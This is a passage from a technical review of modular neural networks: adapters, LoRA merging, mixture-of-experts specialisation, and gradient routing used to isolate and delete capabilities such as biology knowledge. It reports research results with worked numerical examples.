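2. Insert the English adapter, freeze it, and stack a new task adapter on top. Train the task adapter on English sentences with the names marked.
3. Replace the English adapter with the Quechua one, keep the task adapter, and run the model on Quechua.

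MAD-X also adapts the model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. It splits each embedding into halves e₁ and e₂ and computes o₁ = e₁ + F(e₂), then o₂ = e₂ + G(o₁), where F and G are small trained networks. Subtraction reverses both steps, so the same weights can adapt the input with the original steps and the output with the reversed ones.

The Quechua adapter and the task adapter are never trained together. *Modular Deep Learning* suggests that they still work together because both sit between the same frozen layers, which implicitly aligns their outputs.

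Pfeiffer and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 languages on the name-finding task. MAD-X achieved an average F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false names, of 38.2, compared with 32.6 for fine-tuning all of XLM-R Base on the source language. With only the task adapter, the average was 29.8, so the language-specific parts accounted for the gain. With multilingual BERT as the base model, the improvement was much smaller, from 37.1 to 38.6. On question answering, where all the languages had plenty of text, MAD-X did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. The scores are now of historical interest, but the modules could be recombined successfully while adding only 3% to the model's size.

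The study used the same English and Chinese language adapters in all three tasks. Csordás and colleagues' networks failed to learn this kind of reuse for addition. They suspected that routing was the obstacle, and in MAD-X people do the routing by hand. People also decide what counts as a language, where the adapters go and how large they are. *Efficient Test Time Adapter Ensembling for Low-resource Language Varieties* (2021) notes that this scheme needs a separate adapter for every language and is brittle for regional varieties with little reliable data.

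### The original weights stay opaque

Adapters do not make the original model easier to understand. In the sum f_θ(x) + f_φ(x), the first term is the old layer, which is as hard to interpret as before. An analyst who wants to know how MAD-X finds a name in Quechua can point to about 8 million new weights, but those weights are unlabeled, and the text still passes through 270 million old ones that nobody has divided into parts.

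An adapter's name can also mislead people about what it contains. If a company trains a chemistry adapter for a model that has already read a lot of chemistry, the adapter may mostly bring out knowledge already in the frozen weights. Detaching it removes only what the extra training added, so the model may still be able to answer many chemistry questions.

### When the router has to learn

If nobody knows which modules an input needs, the router has to learn to choose them. A soft router gives every module a fractional score and mixes all their outputs. Gradient descent can train it easily, but every module has to run on every input. A hard router switches each module on or off, which saves computation and confines each update to the active modules. But gradient descent can't train a hard router directly, for the same reason it can't train a yes-or-no mask, so designers use reinforcement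 learning, evolutionary search or the Gumbel-Sigmoid.

*Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways in which learned routing fails. The first is instability early in training. The modules start out random, so the router has no basis for choosing between them, but they can't specialise until it sends them consistent inputs. In the researchers' experience, some networks never got past this stage and performed no better than chance. Making the router learn more slowly than the modules often helped.

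In module collapse, the router uses only one or two modules. Suppose the data lie along two lines, and each of three modules can represent one line. One module happens to start closest to the data, so the router selects it. Training improves that module, which makes the router select it even more. It ends up fitting both lines poorly, and the other two modules hardly train.

Overfitting happens when the router has too much freedom in how it combines modules. For example, suppose three modules multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8. If the router can apply up to three in a row, repeats included, it can produce 19 different slopes. Given noisy data from one straight line, it can fit the noise by using a different slope for each small cluster of points. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with depth.

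Trying to prevent one of these failures can cause another. An early routing network rewarded the router for choosing popular modules, to encourage sharing, but Rosenbaum and colleagues note that this can lead to collapse. A later one penalised popular choices instead. Routing by task label helps with both collapse and overfitting, because the router can't tailor its choice to individual examples, but someone has to supply the labels.

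### Skills with numbers instead of names

Ponti and colleagues' system, Polytropon, takes the task labels from people and learns which modules each task needs. It keeps a table with a row for each task and a column for each "skill", where a skill is a small set of added weights such as a LoRA module. The entry zᵢⱼ is close to 1 if task i uses skill j and close to 0 otherwise. The weights for task i are

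θᵢ = θ₀ + Σⱼ zᵢⱼφⱼ / Σⱼ zᵢⱼ

A task that uses skills 1 and 3 gets the original weights plus the average of those two modules. Each layer has its own table of which tasks use which skills. Every task could end up using every skill, so that none specialises. To discourage this, the researchers made the table learn faster than the skills, the opposite of Rosenbaum and colleagues' remedy. *Modular Deep Learning* explains that a fast router learns how the tasks are related before the modules specialise, while a slow one lets the modules specialise first.

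In one experiment, agents followed written instructions in a simulated grid world whose designers had listed the skills each level required. Agents with a learned table needed fewer attempts to master the levels than agents given the designers' list. In another experiment, BART Large was trained on 120 language tasks and then adapted to 20 new ones from a few examples each. Its average score was 56.9 with a learned table, 53.9 with one shared module and 43.0 with an "expert" allocation. The last comparison overstates the benefit of the learned table, because the expert allocation only gave each task one of four modules according to its broad type, such as classification or question answering.

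The finished table is easy to read. With four skills, most of the tasks from a standard language-understanding test used skill 1, skill 2 or both. But the table shows only which tasks share weights, so finding out what skill 2 does would require further tests. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) later treated each person as a task and used that person's row as a "style vector".

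It is also doubtful that Polytropon works because it recombines skills. *Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization* (2022) tested this on a larger model, along with a finer-grained router that mixes blocks of each module separately. The table gives accuracy on new tasks for three ways of adapting.

| Router used in training | Adapt routing and skills | Average all skills, then fine-tune | Adapt routing only |
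|---|---|---|---|
| Polytropon | 68.0% | 67.8% | 66.4% |
| Finer version | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.3% |

A single shared adapter reached 66.0%, as did a set of modules routed randomly during training. Learned routing therefore helped during training, but afterwards blending all the skills into one adapter worked as well as choosing among them. The study concludes that routing helps mainly by reducing conflict between tasks during training. The differences are small, and scores typically varied by about one point between seeds. The last column shows that a model can adapt fairly well by remixing frozen modules, at least with the finer router.

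### Merging adapters from different sources

*Adapters as Data* (2026) reports that public repositories now hold hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and describes combining them as still "heuristic and unstable". People who merge adapters from a repository are usually combining ones that were not trained to work together, whereas MAD-X trains one adapter on top of another.

*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) combined four adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, after checking each for defects. Simply merging them one after another cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 60.3%, and on programming problems from 62.8% to 44.5%. Including one defective adapter roughly doubled the loss in mathematics. Two more careful merging rules kept the mathematics score within a standard error of the original, so the merging method caused much of the loss.

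Other recent results are also mixed. *Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA* (2026) found that merging five separately trained adapters performed worse than training one adapter on all five domains. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) reports little destructive interference, but its method selects and weights adapters for each input and gives unrelated ones almost no weight. This result is good evidence for routing between adapters, but weaker evidence that they can all be active together.

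One remedy is to stop the adapters from overlapping. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) forced the merged updates to be exactly perpendicular, which removes direct interference. But the adapters' meanings, such as an object and a visual style, still didn't separate as earlier work had assumed. Separating the weights didn't guarantee separate functions, just as separate wiring doesn't in clustered networks. Mismatched output sizes can also be a problem. *LoRAtorio* (2025) notes that image adapters made by volunteers can differ drastically in the size of their outputs, because their makers use different data and undocumented settings.

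*New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) identifies a further difficulty with merging LoRA adapters, which arises because each adapter has two matrices, A and B. Only the product BA affects the model, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. If A and B are single numbers, for example, one adapter might have B = 2 and A = 3, and another B = −2 and A = −3. Both products are 6, so the adapters do the same thing. But averaging the Bs and the As separately gives 0 and 0, so the merged adapter does nothing.

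Training adapters with merging in mind can make them more accurate once merged. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) introduced a progressive training method that raised the average accuracy of linearly merged adapters on LLaMA-2-7B from 47.2% to 58.5%.

### The same adapter trained twice

Adapters trained on the same task from different seeds can have very different weights but nearly the same effect. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared 15 LoRA adapters for a model that predicts brain activity. The weight changes from two seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.026, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But the adapters' effects on the predictions had a correlation of 0.934 under a shared readout, the final step that turns the model's activity into predictions. Pairing an adapter with a readout trained for another seed's adapter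 lowered the score by only 0.0012, less than the normal variation between seeds.

The weights differ because of how LoRA is initialized. Matrix A usually starts with random values and changes little during training, while B starts at zero. A determines which input directions the adapter responds to, and two small sets of random directions hardly overlap in a space of a thousand or so dimensions. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) found this pattern in adapters trained for reasoning. Between two seeds, the main output directions had a similarity of 0.99 and the main input directions 0.07.

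*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) explains why the similarity is still above zero on average. All runs use the same frozen model and data, so they start with the same gradient, and each moves at least partly in the direction that lowers the loss. This explanation relies on a linear approximation of the loss near the starting point, so it applies best to small updates.

Whether two such adapters can be blended seems to depend on what the engineer averages. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* averaged the products BA from two seeds and found almost no increase in loss. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* interpolated the adapters' parameters instead, and at points between the two adapters, ordinary adapters did clearly worse than those trained with its own method. One reason for the difference may be that parameters can cancel when averaged, as in the example above.

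An overlap score computed from the weights would therefore classify these adapters as unrelated modules, although one could replace another on the same frozen model. An adapter trained on one base model is unlikely to work on a separately trained one, even of the same size, because the neurons it reads from and writes to are not in the same order in both models.

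## Training experts that can work without the rest

Unlike adapters, which leave the original model undivided, a mixture of experts has separate parts from the start of training. In each layer, many small networks called experts replace one large feedforward network, and each token uses only a few of them. Developers chose this design mainly to save computation. In an ordinary mixture of experts, a small group of experts usually can't do a task without the rest, even though each expert looks like a ready-made module.

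### How a token reaches its experts

Each token arrives at a layer as a list of numbers, its hidden state x. The router usually multiplies x by a matrix W to give every expert i a score rᵢ. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ)

The model runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities:

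y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), over the top k experts

Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token. The attention layers have no experts, so all tokens use the same ones.

To prevent module collapse, developers add a load-balancing penalty:

L_LB = n Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. If each token uses one expert, the penalty is 1 when all experts get equal shares and n when a single expert gets every token with certainty. The penalty keeps all the experts in use, but it doesn't favour any particular division of labour.

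### Why experts aren't modules by default

A standard model selects experts separately for each token, often by word type. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, grouped tokens by the experts that processed them in such a model, and got clusters such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Ai2's *EMO* (2026), from the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, gives the example of a health article. The standard model mostly groups its tokens with those of any other text that uses words like "the" or "your". Almost every text contains all of these word types, so almost every task needs most of the experts. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 25% of experts that a subject used most, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, and when they kept 12.5%, it fell by about 15.

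*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the choice of experts to the hidden states. Because the router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores. Experts therefore specialise by topic only where the hidden states already differ by topic. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, the word "apple" used many of the same experts in everyday text and in programming text, but the overlap was smaller in later layers. In some later layers, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used almost the same set of experts until the model started writing its answer.

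Ordinary models specialise somewhat by topic, but this specialisation doesn't follow the boundaries between experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models by how much they contributed to each domain, and kept the top 6.25%. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. Many experts contained top neurons for several domains, although tokens from a domain tended to go to the experts with more than their share of its top neurons.

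Removing experts gives a more direct test. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) studied a model that had 128 experts and used 8 per token. It registered six families of experts in advance, then switched off each family to see whether this impaired only that family's supposed speciality. Only the Arabic family passed reliably. The results for the other five depended on the choice of text, score or statistical threshold.

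### Experts for named domains

A developer can instead decide in advance what each expert is for. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Llama-2 7B and trained them separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then used the feedforward layers of these copies and of the original model as four experts, averaged all the other weights, and trained the combined model on all the data. It averaged 47.9 across several kinds of task, compared with 40.7 for Llama-2 7B and 46.3 for a mixture that started from four identical copies and trained on the same data.

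Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude that the experts' original specialisation only partly survived the joint training. Without load balancing, the model relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert. With load balancing, the model used the code expert most for both code and mathematics.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids joint training so that organisations can contribute experts without sharing their data. It starts with a model trained on public text. Each data owner gets a version with two experts per layer, both starting as copies of the public model's feedforward network. The owner trains one expert while the other expert and the attention layers stay frozen. Because all the owners train against the same frozen parts, their experts can later work together, much as MAD-X's separately trained language and task adapters do. In a version with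 four experts, the average score was 46.7 when the experts were trained alongside the frozen expert and 38.8 when they were trained without it.

Each expert also has its own row of the router matrix, which starts as the average embedding of documents from the expert's dataset and then trains along with the expert. Adding or removing an expert means adding or removing its row. The full model, which has one public expert and seven for domains such as news, code and mathematics, scored 52.4 on average, compared with 42.4 for the public model.

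Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks. It also removes all the weights trained on the news dataset, which is a stronger guarantee than detaching an adapter from a base model already trained on similar text. But most of the skill remains, since the public model alone scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model. The added experts supplied most of the ability in mathematics, where the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5.

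*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends this approach to later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, and lets developers upgrade one expert without retraining the others.

Named domains require someone to label the training data, and many documents don't fit a single label. Ai2 adds that it isn't obvious which experts to use when a new domain comes up after training. In *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), however, small models trained on clearly separable domains did better with a router based on those domains than with any of the learned routers tested. The difficulty with named domains may be that real text rarely separates so clearly.

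### An attempt without named domains

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, tried to get specialised experts from unlabelled text by changing the load-balancing penalty. Leaving out constants, they minimised

L_MI = −H(m) + average of H(m | x)

H is entropy, which is high when probabilities are spread evenly and zero when one option is certain. H(m) measures how evenly the model uses its experts overall, and H(m | x) measures how uncertain the router is about one token. With two experts, the loss is −0.69 if the router sends half the tokens to one expert with certainty and half to the other. The loss is 0 if the router splits every token evenly between them, or always sends every token to the same one. Minimising the loss therefore encourages the router to make firm choices that differ between tokens.

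The model's use of experts varied more between kinds of text than that of a mixture trained with a standard penalty. Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on Python code with a term that favored using fewer experts. Afterwards they could remove 40% to 50% of its parameters without reducing its programming accuracy.

They compared this result with removing whole layers, not with removing experts from a standard mixture. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, it did no better than standard mixtures and became much worse with fewer than 40% of its experts. A likely reason is that the penalty applies to each token separately, so a router can satisfy it by consistently sending commas to one expert and verbs to another, just as well as by separating chemistry from law.

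### One pool of experts per document

EMO links the tokens of a document together. During training, all of them must choose their experts from the same pool, while other documents can use other pools. The router selects the pool itself. For a document of T tokens, the pool D contains the d experts with the highest average probability:

D = top d experts by (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(i)

The probabilities of experts outside the pool become zero, and the rest are scaled up so that they add up to 1 again:

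p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σ_{j∈D} pₜ(j), for each expert i in D

Each token then uses the k experts with the highest p̂ₜ(i), and the model weights their outputs by these new probabilities.

Take a three-word document, "The fever subsided", and a layer with six experts, of which each token uses two. The router might give these probabilities:

| Token | A | B | C | D | E | F | Standard choice | Choice within the pool |
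|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | D, E | D, B |
| fever | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | A, B | A, B |
| subsided | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | C, A | A, B |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 | | |

In a standard model, these three tokens use five of the six experts. If the document is limited to a pool of three, A, B and D, then "The" can no longer use E, so it uses B instead. Its probabilities for A, B and D add up to 0.55, and dividing by 0.55 raises the weight on D from 0.40 to 0.73 and the weight on B from 0.10 to 0.18. Training then adjusts A, B and D to handle this kind of document, including its ordinary words.

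The pool size d controls how strict the rule is. If d equals k, all tokens in a document use the same experts, and if d equals the total number of experts, the model is a standard mixture. Wang and colleagues draw a new d at random for each document, from k up to the number of experts the router can choose from. In shorter training runs, they tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. A model trained with d fixed at 32 scored 36.6% when it used 32 experts and 33.6% with all its experts available. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

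The pool rule conflicts with load balancing if the load-balancing penalty is calculated over only a few documents at a time, as is common. The penalty then pushes each document's tokens towards many experts, while the pool rule keeps them within the document's pool. Wang and colleagues found training unstable under these conditions. They fixed this by measuring expert use across many documents, so that each document can stay within its pool while the documents together use all the experts.

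### What a small group can do

Wang and colleagues trained EMO on 1 trillion tokens. It has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for any token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one shared expert, and 8 of the 128 are active for any token. For comparison, they trained a standard mixture with the same architecture on the same data.

With all its experts, EMO was slightly worse than the standard model on four of five groups of tests. It solved 12.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 13.9% for the standard model, and scored 57.9, compared with 59.7, on five tests that require written answers. It scored slightly higher on MMLU, with 42.8% compared with 42.4%. The pool rule may slightly lower scores, though Wang and colleagues are roughly right to describe the two models as matching.

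To make a smaller model for a subject, the researchers ran some example questions through EMO, ranked the experts in each layer by average probability and discarded the lowest-ranked ones. The table shows the results without further training. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Experts kept | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
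| 32 (25%) | 41.4% | 17.6% | 11.7% |
| 16 (12.5%) | 39.9% | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 14.7% | 6.9% |

EMO's MMLU score fell by about 1 point with only 25% of the experts and by about 3 points with only 12.5%. The standard model's score fell by 10 and 15 points. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so a 3-point fall removes about a sixth of EMO's advantage over guessing, while a 15-point fall would remove almost all of the standard model's. The GSM8K scores are less informative because even the full models solve only about one problem in eight.

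The averages for both subject tests exclude the catch-all category "other", since it isn't a specific domain. In the shorter runs, groups of 32 and 8 EMO experts did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch, but as well or better on the remaining subjects. Wang and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that the skills are localised. It also means that a small group is a poor substitute for a general model.

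Choosing a group of experts with a single prompt worked about as well as using a full set of validation questions, although each MMLU prompt contained five solved examples and each GSM8K prompt contained eight. With five prompts that had no solved examples, accuracy fell only modestly. A selection method that took more compute gave similar accuracy in EMO, but didn't fix the poor accuracy of small groups in the standard model.

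These tests show that a group of experts, together with the full attention layers, is sufficient for a subject. Showing that the group is also necessary would require ablating it from the full model. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off the groups that handle gambling or dangerous biology, but haven't tested this. They did fine-tune a group of 32 experts separately and return it to the full set of 128. This improved the full model, though not to the level of the 32 experts on their own.

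### Topics instead of word types

EMO's experts appear to specialise by subject. Wang and colleagues sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters, based on which experts the tokens used. Claude, an AI model, described the clusters, which included health, US politics, news reporting, and film and music reviews. Most tokens from a document fell into the same cluster, but the pool rule directly encourages that, so this is weak evidence that the model groups documents by topic.

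A comparison between documents is more convincing. Wang and colleagues used 20 million web pages that an existing dataset had sorted into 24 domains, and measured how similar expert use was between each pair of domains. Most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.6 in the standard model, but similarities in EMO were often below 0.4, particularly in later layers. Expert use in EMO was also more similar between related domains than between unrelated ones. The early layers showed little division by domain in either model.

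### The choices that remain

Wang and colleagues say that EMO needs no "human-defined priors", and it does work without domain labels or a preset number of subjects. But it relies on document boundaries, which people choose. People usually write a document about one subject, so the boundaries carry information about topics that the tokens alone would not. Putting a boundary at every sentence, or joining everything by the same author into one document, would probably produce different groups.

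EMO's designers also choose the number of experts, the range of pool sizes and the scope of load balancing, and anyone who extracts a group of experts has to supply a task. However, EMO replaces detailed labels with a much weaker signal, whereas other methods use labelled data to steer updates towards chosen weights.

The pool rule works better when applied from the beginning of training, though some modularity can develop late. Wang and colleagues took the standard model after 1 trillion tokens and applied the rule only for the last 50 billion. With 16 experts, this model scored 35.4% on MMLU, compared with 39.9% for EMO.

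### Whether the groups would form again

Apparently no one has published a test of whether a second EMO training run with a new random seed would produce the same groups. Wang and colleagues varied the examples and the method used to choose experts, but they measured the accuracy of the resulting groups, not how many experts the groups shared.

Such a test would have to match the experts first, because their numbering, like that of neurons, is arbitrary in each run. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) matches the experts of two models by their weights, then aligns the neurons within each pair. Afterwards, blends of the two models' weights also had low loss. This suggests the paired experts are compatible, but it doesn't show that a group for medicine in one model corresponds to a group for medicine in the other.

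The closest positive result comes from *PRISM* (2026), which trained a vision model with a mixture of experts to learn from several existing models, its teachers. After matching, different seeds gave similar divisions of the experts by teacher, with sharper divisions in the early and middle layers than in the deepest one. However, the developers had chosen the teachers, so each run had the same named sources to divide between its experts, whereas EMO has no such list. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that EMO's groups would recur, since it found that very different routing arrangements can produce equally good language models.

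## Sending chosen data to chosen weights

EMO's router determines which experts learn from which text, using document boundaries as a weak signal. In gradient routing, people label training examples that teach a chosen capability and decide which weights those examples may change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) used the method mainly to concentrate an unwanted capability in one region of a network and then delete that region.

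### One training step

Take a network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons. The general neuron is permanent, while the removable neuron collects the capability that someone may later want to delete. The output is

y = a·u·x + b·v·x

Here u and a are the weights into and out of the general neuron, and v and b are those of the removable neuron. Suppose x, u, a and b are all 1 and v is 0.5, so the output y is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The correct answer is 2.5, and the loss is ½(y − 2.5)². With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training changes all four weights, so both neurons learn from the example.

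A mask can confine the learning in three ways:

- **Weight gradients.** The computer calculates every slope as usual but sets those for a and u to zero before the update.
- **Activation gradients.** The computer uses the general neuron's activation in the prediction but treats it as a constant when calculating slopes. This protects u, but a still changes, because it multiplies that constant.
- **Activations.** The computer sets the general neuron to zero during the prediction. The output drops to 0.5, the error doubles, and the removable neuron learns to produce the whole answer instead of the missing part.

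| What the mask blocks | a | u | b | v | Output after the step | Output without the removable neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.84 | 1.21 |
| Weight gradients | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Activation gradients | 1.1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.10 |
| Activations | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.77 | 1.00 |

The general neuron alone gave 1.00 before the step, so anything above that in the last column has leaked into the part that stays.

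Cloud and colleagues masked activation gradients by replacing a layer's activation h with m·h + (1 − m)·[h]stop, where "stop" again marks a constant. This expression always equals h, but it multiplies the slopes by m, which depends on the training example. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) masked weight gradients instead, which prevents the leak through a and leaves the training of earlier layers undisturbed. In the example, a layer that supplied x would normally receive a slope of −1.5, but masking the general neuron's activation gradient would change this to −0.5.

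### From digits to virology

Cloud and colleagues first trained an autoencoder to compress MNIST digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the images. They routed digits 0 to 4 to one half of this code and digits 5 to 9 to the other. To see what each half contained, they trained a separate decoder on it, leaving the code unchanged. When rebuilding images from the second half alone, the decoder had an average error per pixel of about 0.32 for digits 0 to 4 and less than 0.09 for digits 5 to 9, with little variation over 20 runs. The split depended on a penalty that kept the code's values small. Without it, a code trained on some digits still contains enough information to rebuild the others.

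Next, the researchers removed the topic of forests from a language model with 28 million parameters. The "forget" set was the 20% of children's stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. The researchers added neurons to the model, routed selected tokens from these stories to the new neurons during training, and then deleted those neurons. Brief fine-tuning on other stories repaired some of the damage from the deletion.

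The baseline was data filtering, which trains a new model without the labelled forest stories. When every forest story had a label, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain on the topic. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the topic than filtering did, and this advantage remained after retraining on 64 forest stories. But the routed model was worse at other stories, and its performance on them fell further as more data was routed.

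Routing gave a less clear result in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it initially harmed performance on general text more than on biology. The effect became selective only after 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text. After retraining on two biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. The biology figure was almost the same when the 20 routed tokens were excluded, so the deleted neurons had held information about more than those words.

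*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) offers an explanation for the general damage. Neurons that run side by side can come to depend on one another's outputs even if they learn from different data. The researchers used masks so that repeated stories updated one set of neurons and all other stories updated a second, general set. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the neurons trained on repeated stories also did more harm as training went on.

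### Why unlabelled examples follow

Filtering removes only labelled examples, so the whole network still learns the capability from any unlabelled ones. Routing can do better because unlabelled examples of the same kind also tend to update the chosen region, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

The two-neuron network shows how this could happen. Suppose labelled examples have raised the removable neuron's contribution from 0.5 to 1.4. A similar example then arrives without a label, so the computer masks nothing. The output is 2.4 and the error is −0.1 instead of −1. The general neuron's weights therefore change by 0.01 instead of 0.1, because the removable neuron already provides most of the answer.

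The removable region must be active on unlabelled examples for this to work. DEMix, an older design, gives each domain its own expert and runs only one at a time. In Cloud and colleagues' version, the general expert processed unlabelled forest stories alone, so it had to learn about forests itself. Deleting the forest expert made the model worse at forest stories only when every forest story was labelled.

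Absorption can also extend to related concepts. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model in which the token "California" could update only one of the numbers that pass between the middle layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though only "California" had been routed.

In another experiment, an agent had to reach diamonds in a small grid and avoid ghosts, but only some training episodes were labeled with which it had reached. The researchers routed the labeled episodes to a diamond expert or a ghost expert, then used the diamond expert alone. With labels on 5% of squares, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as many labels.

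### Measuring what leaks

Shilov and colleagues call their method selective gradient masking. Examples labelled as the target update only the removable weights. For some examples known to be general, the method sets the removable weights to zero so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other examples, including uncertain ones, train the whole network.

They tested it by removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. The removable region was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feedforward neurons in each layer. To measure leakage, they calculated

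leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage with filtering would be 100%, because an ordinary model learns from every token that the filter misses. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

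However, the model learned English more slowly than a filtered model did. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it finished training with about the same English loss as the filtered model had after 80% of its training.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. With no masks applied, Spanish examples produced much larger updates to the removable weights than English examples did, but the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages. Update size therefore can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked, and the researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters too.

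### The cost of removing biology

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, using labels from an automatic classifier. The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would need to match each method's loss. A higher figure is better for biology, which the methods are meant to remove, and worse for everything else. A negative figure means the method reached a lower loss than ordinary training.

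| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The paper also reports a general penalty of 6% for masking. Filtering improved performance on general subjects because the researchers did the same amount of training on only the remaining articles. Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the strict filter did.

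The removed knowledge was slow to return. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an even mix of biology and other articles until it matched the ordinary model on biology. This took 350 steps after masking, 350 after strict filtering and 325 after filtering biology alone. A model altered by RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, needed only 50. The 350 steps used 92 million biology tokens, about two-thirds of the number in the training set, so the masked model had to relearn much of the subject. But when the researchers matched the masked model for general ability with the one that had only biology filtered out, the masked model recovered faster at first, so some of the removal may have been shallow.

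A developer might want to keep the model as it was before deletion for trusted users, but strong isolation makes that model worse. Its knowledge of biology was what an ordinary model would reach with 85% less training. Looser masks reduced this shortfall to 30%, but they also lowered the biology figure after deletion from 99% to 88%.

### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several capabilities in one model. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each capability to every feedforward layer. Text about virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. When training on general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that the shared weights work with or without it.

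The more often labelled text updates the shared weights, the less well the module isolates the capability. Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. They tested a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, varying how often labelled text updated the shared weights from never to always. This raised the score on topics whose modules remained from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the score on topics whose modules were removed from 0.69 to 0.89. Fine-tuning on the removed topics raised their score further, to between 0.78 and 0.97.

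They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering and resisted fine-tuning about as well. But the fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens per domain, and Roland and colleagues expect larger attacks to recover some ability even from filtered models.

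LoRA adapters trained on top of a filtered model did about as well in the main test. When all four adapters were active, performance fell in every domain, which is consistent with the earlier problems merging adapters. GRAM's virology performance held steady with all four modules active, even though they had never been active together during training.

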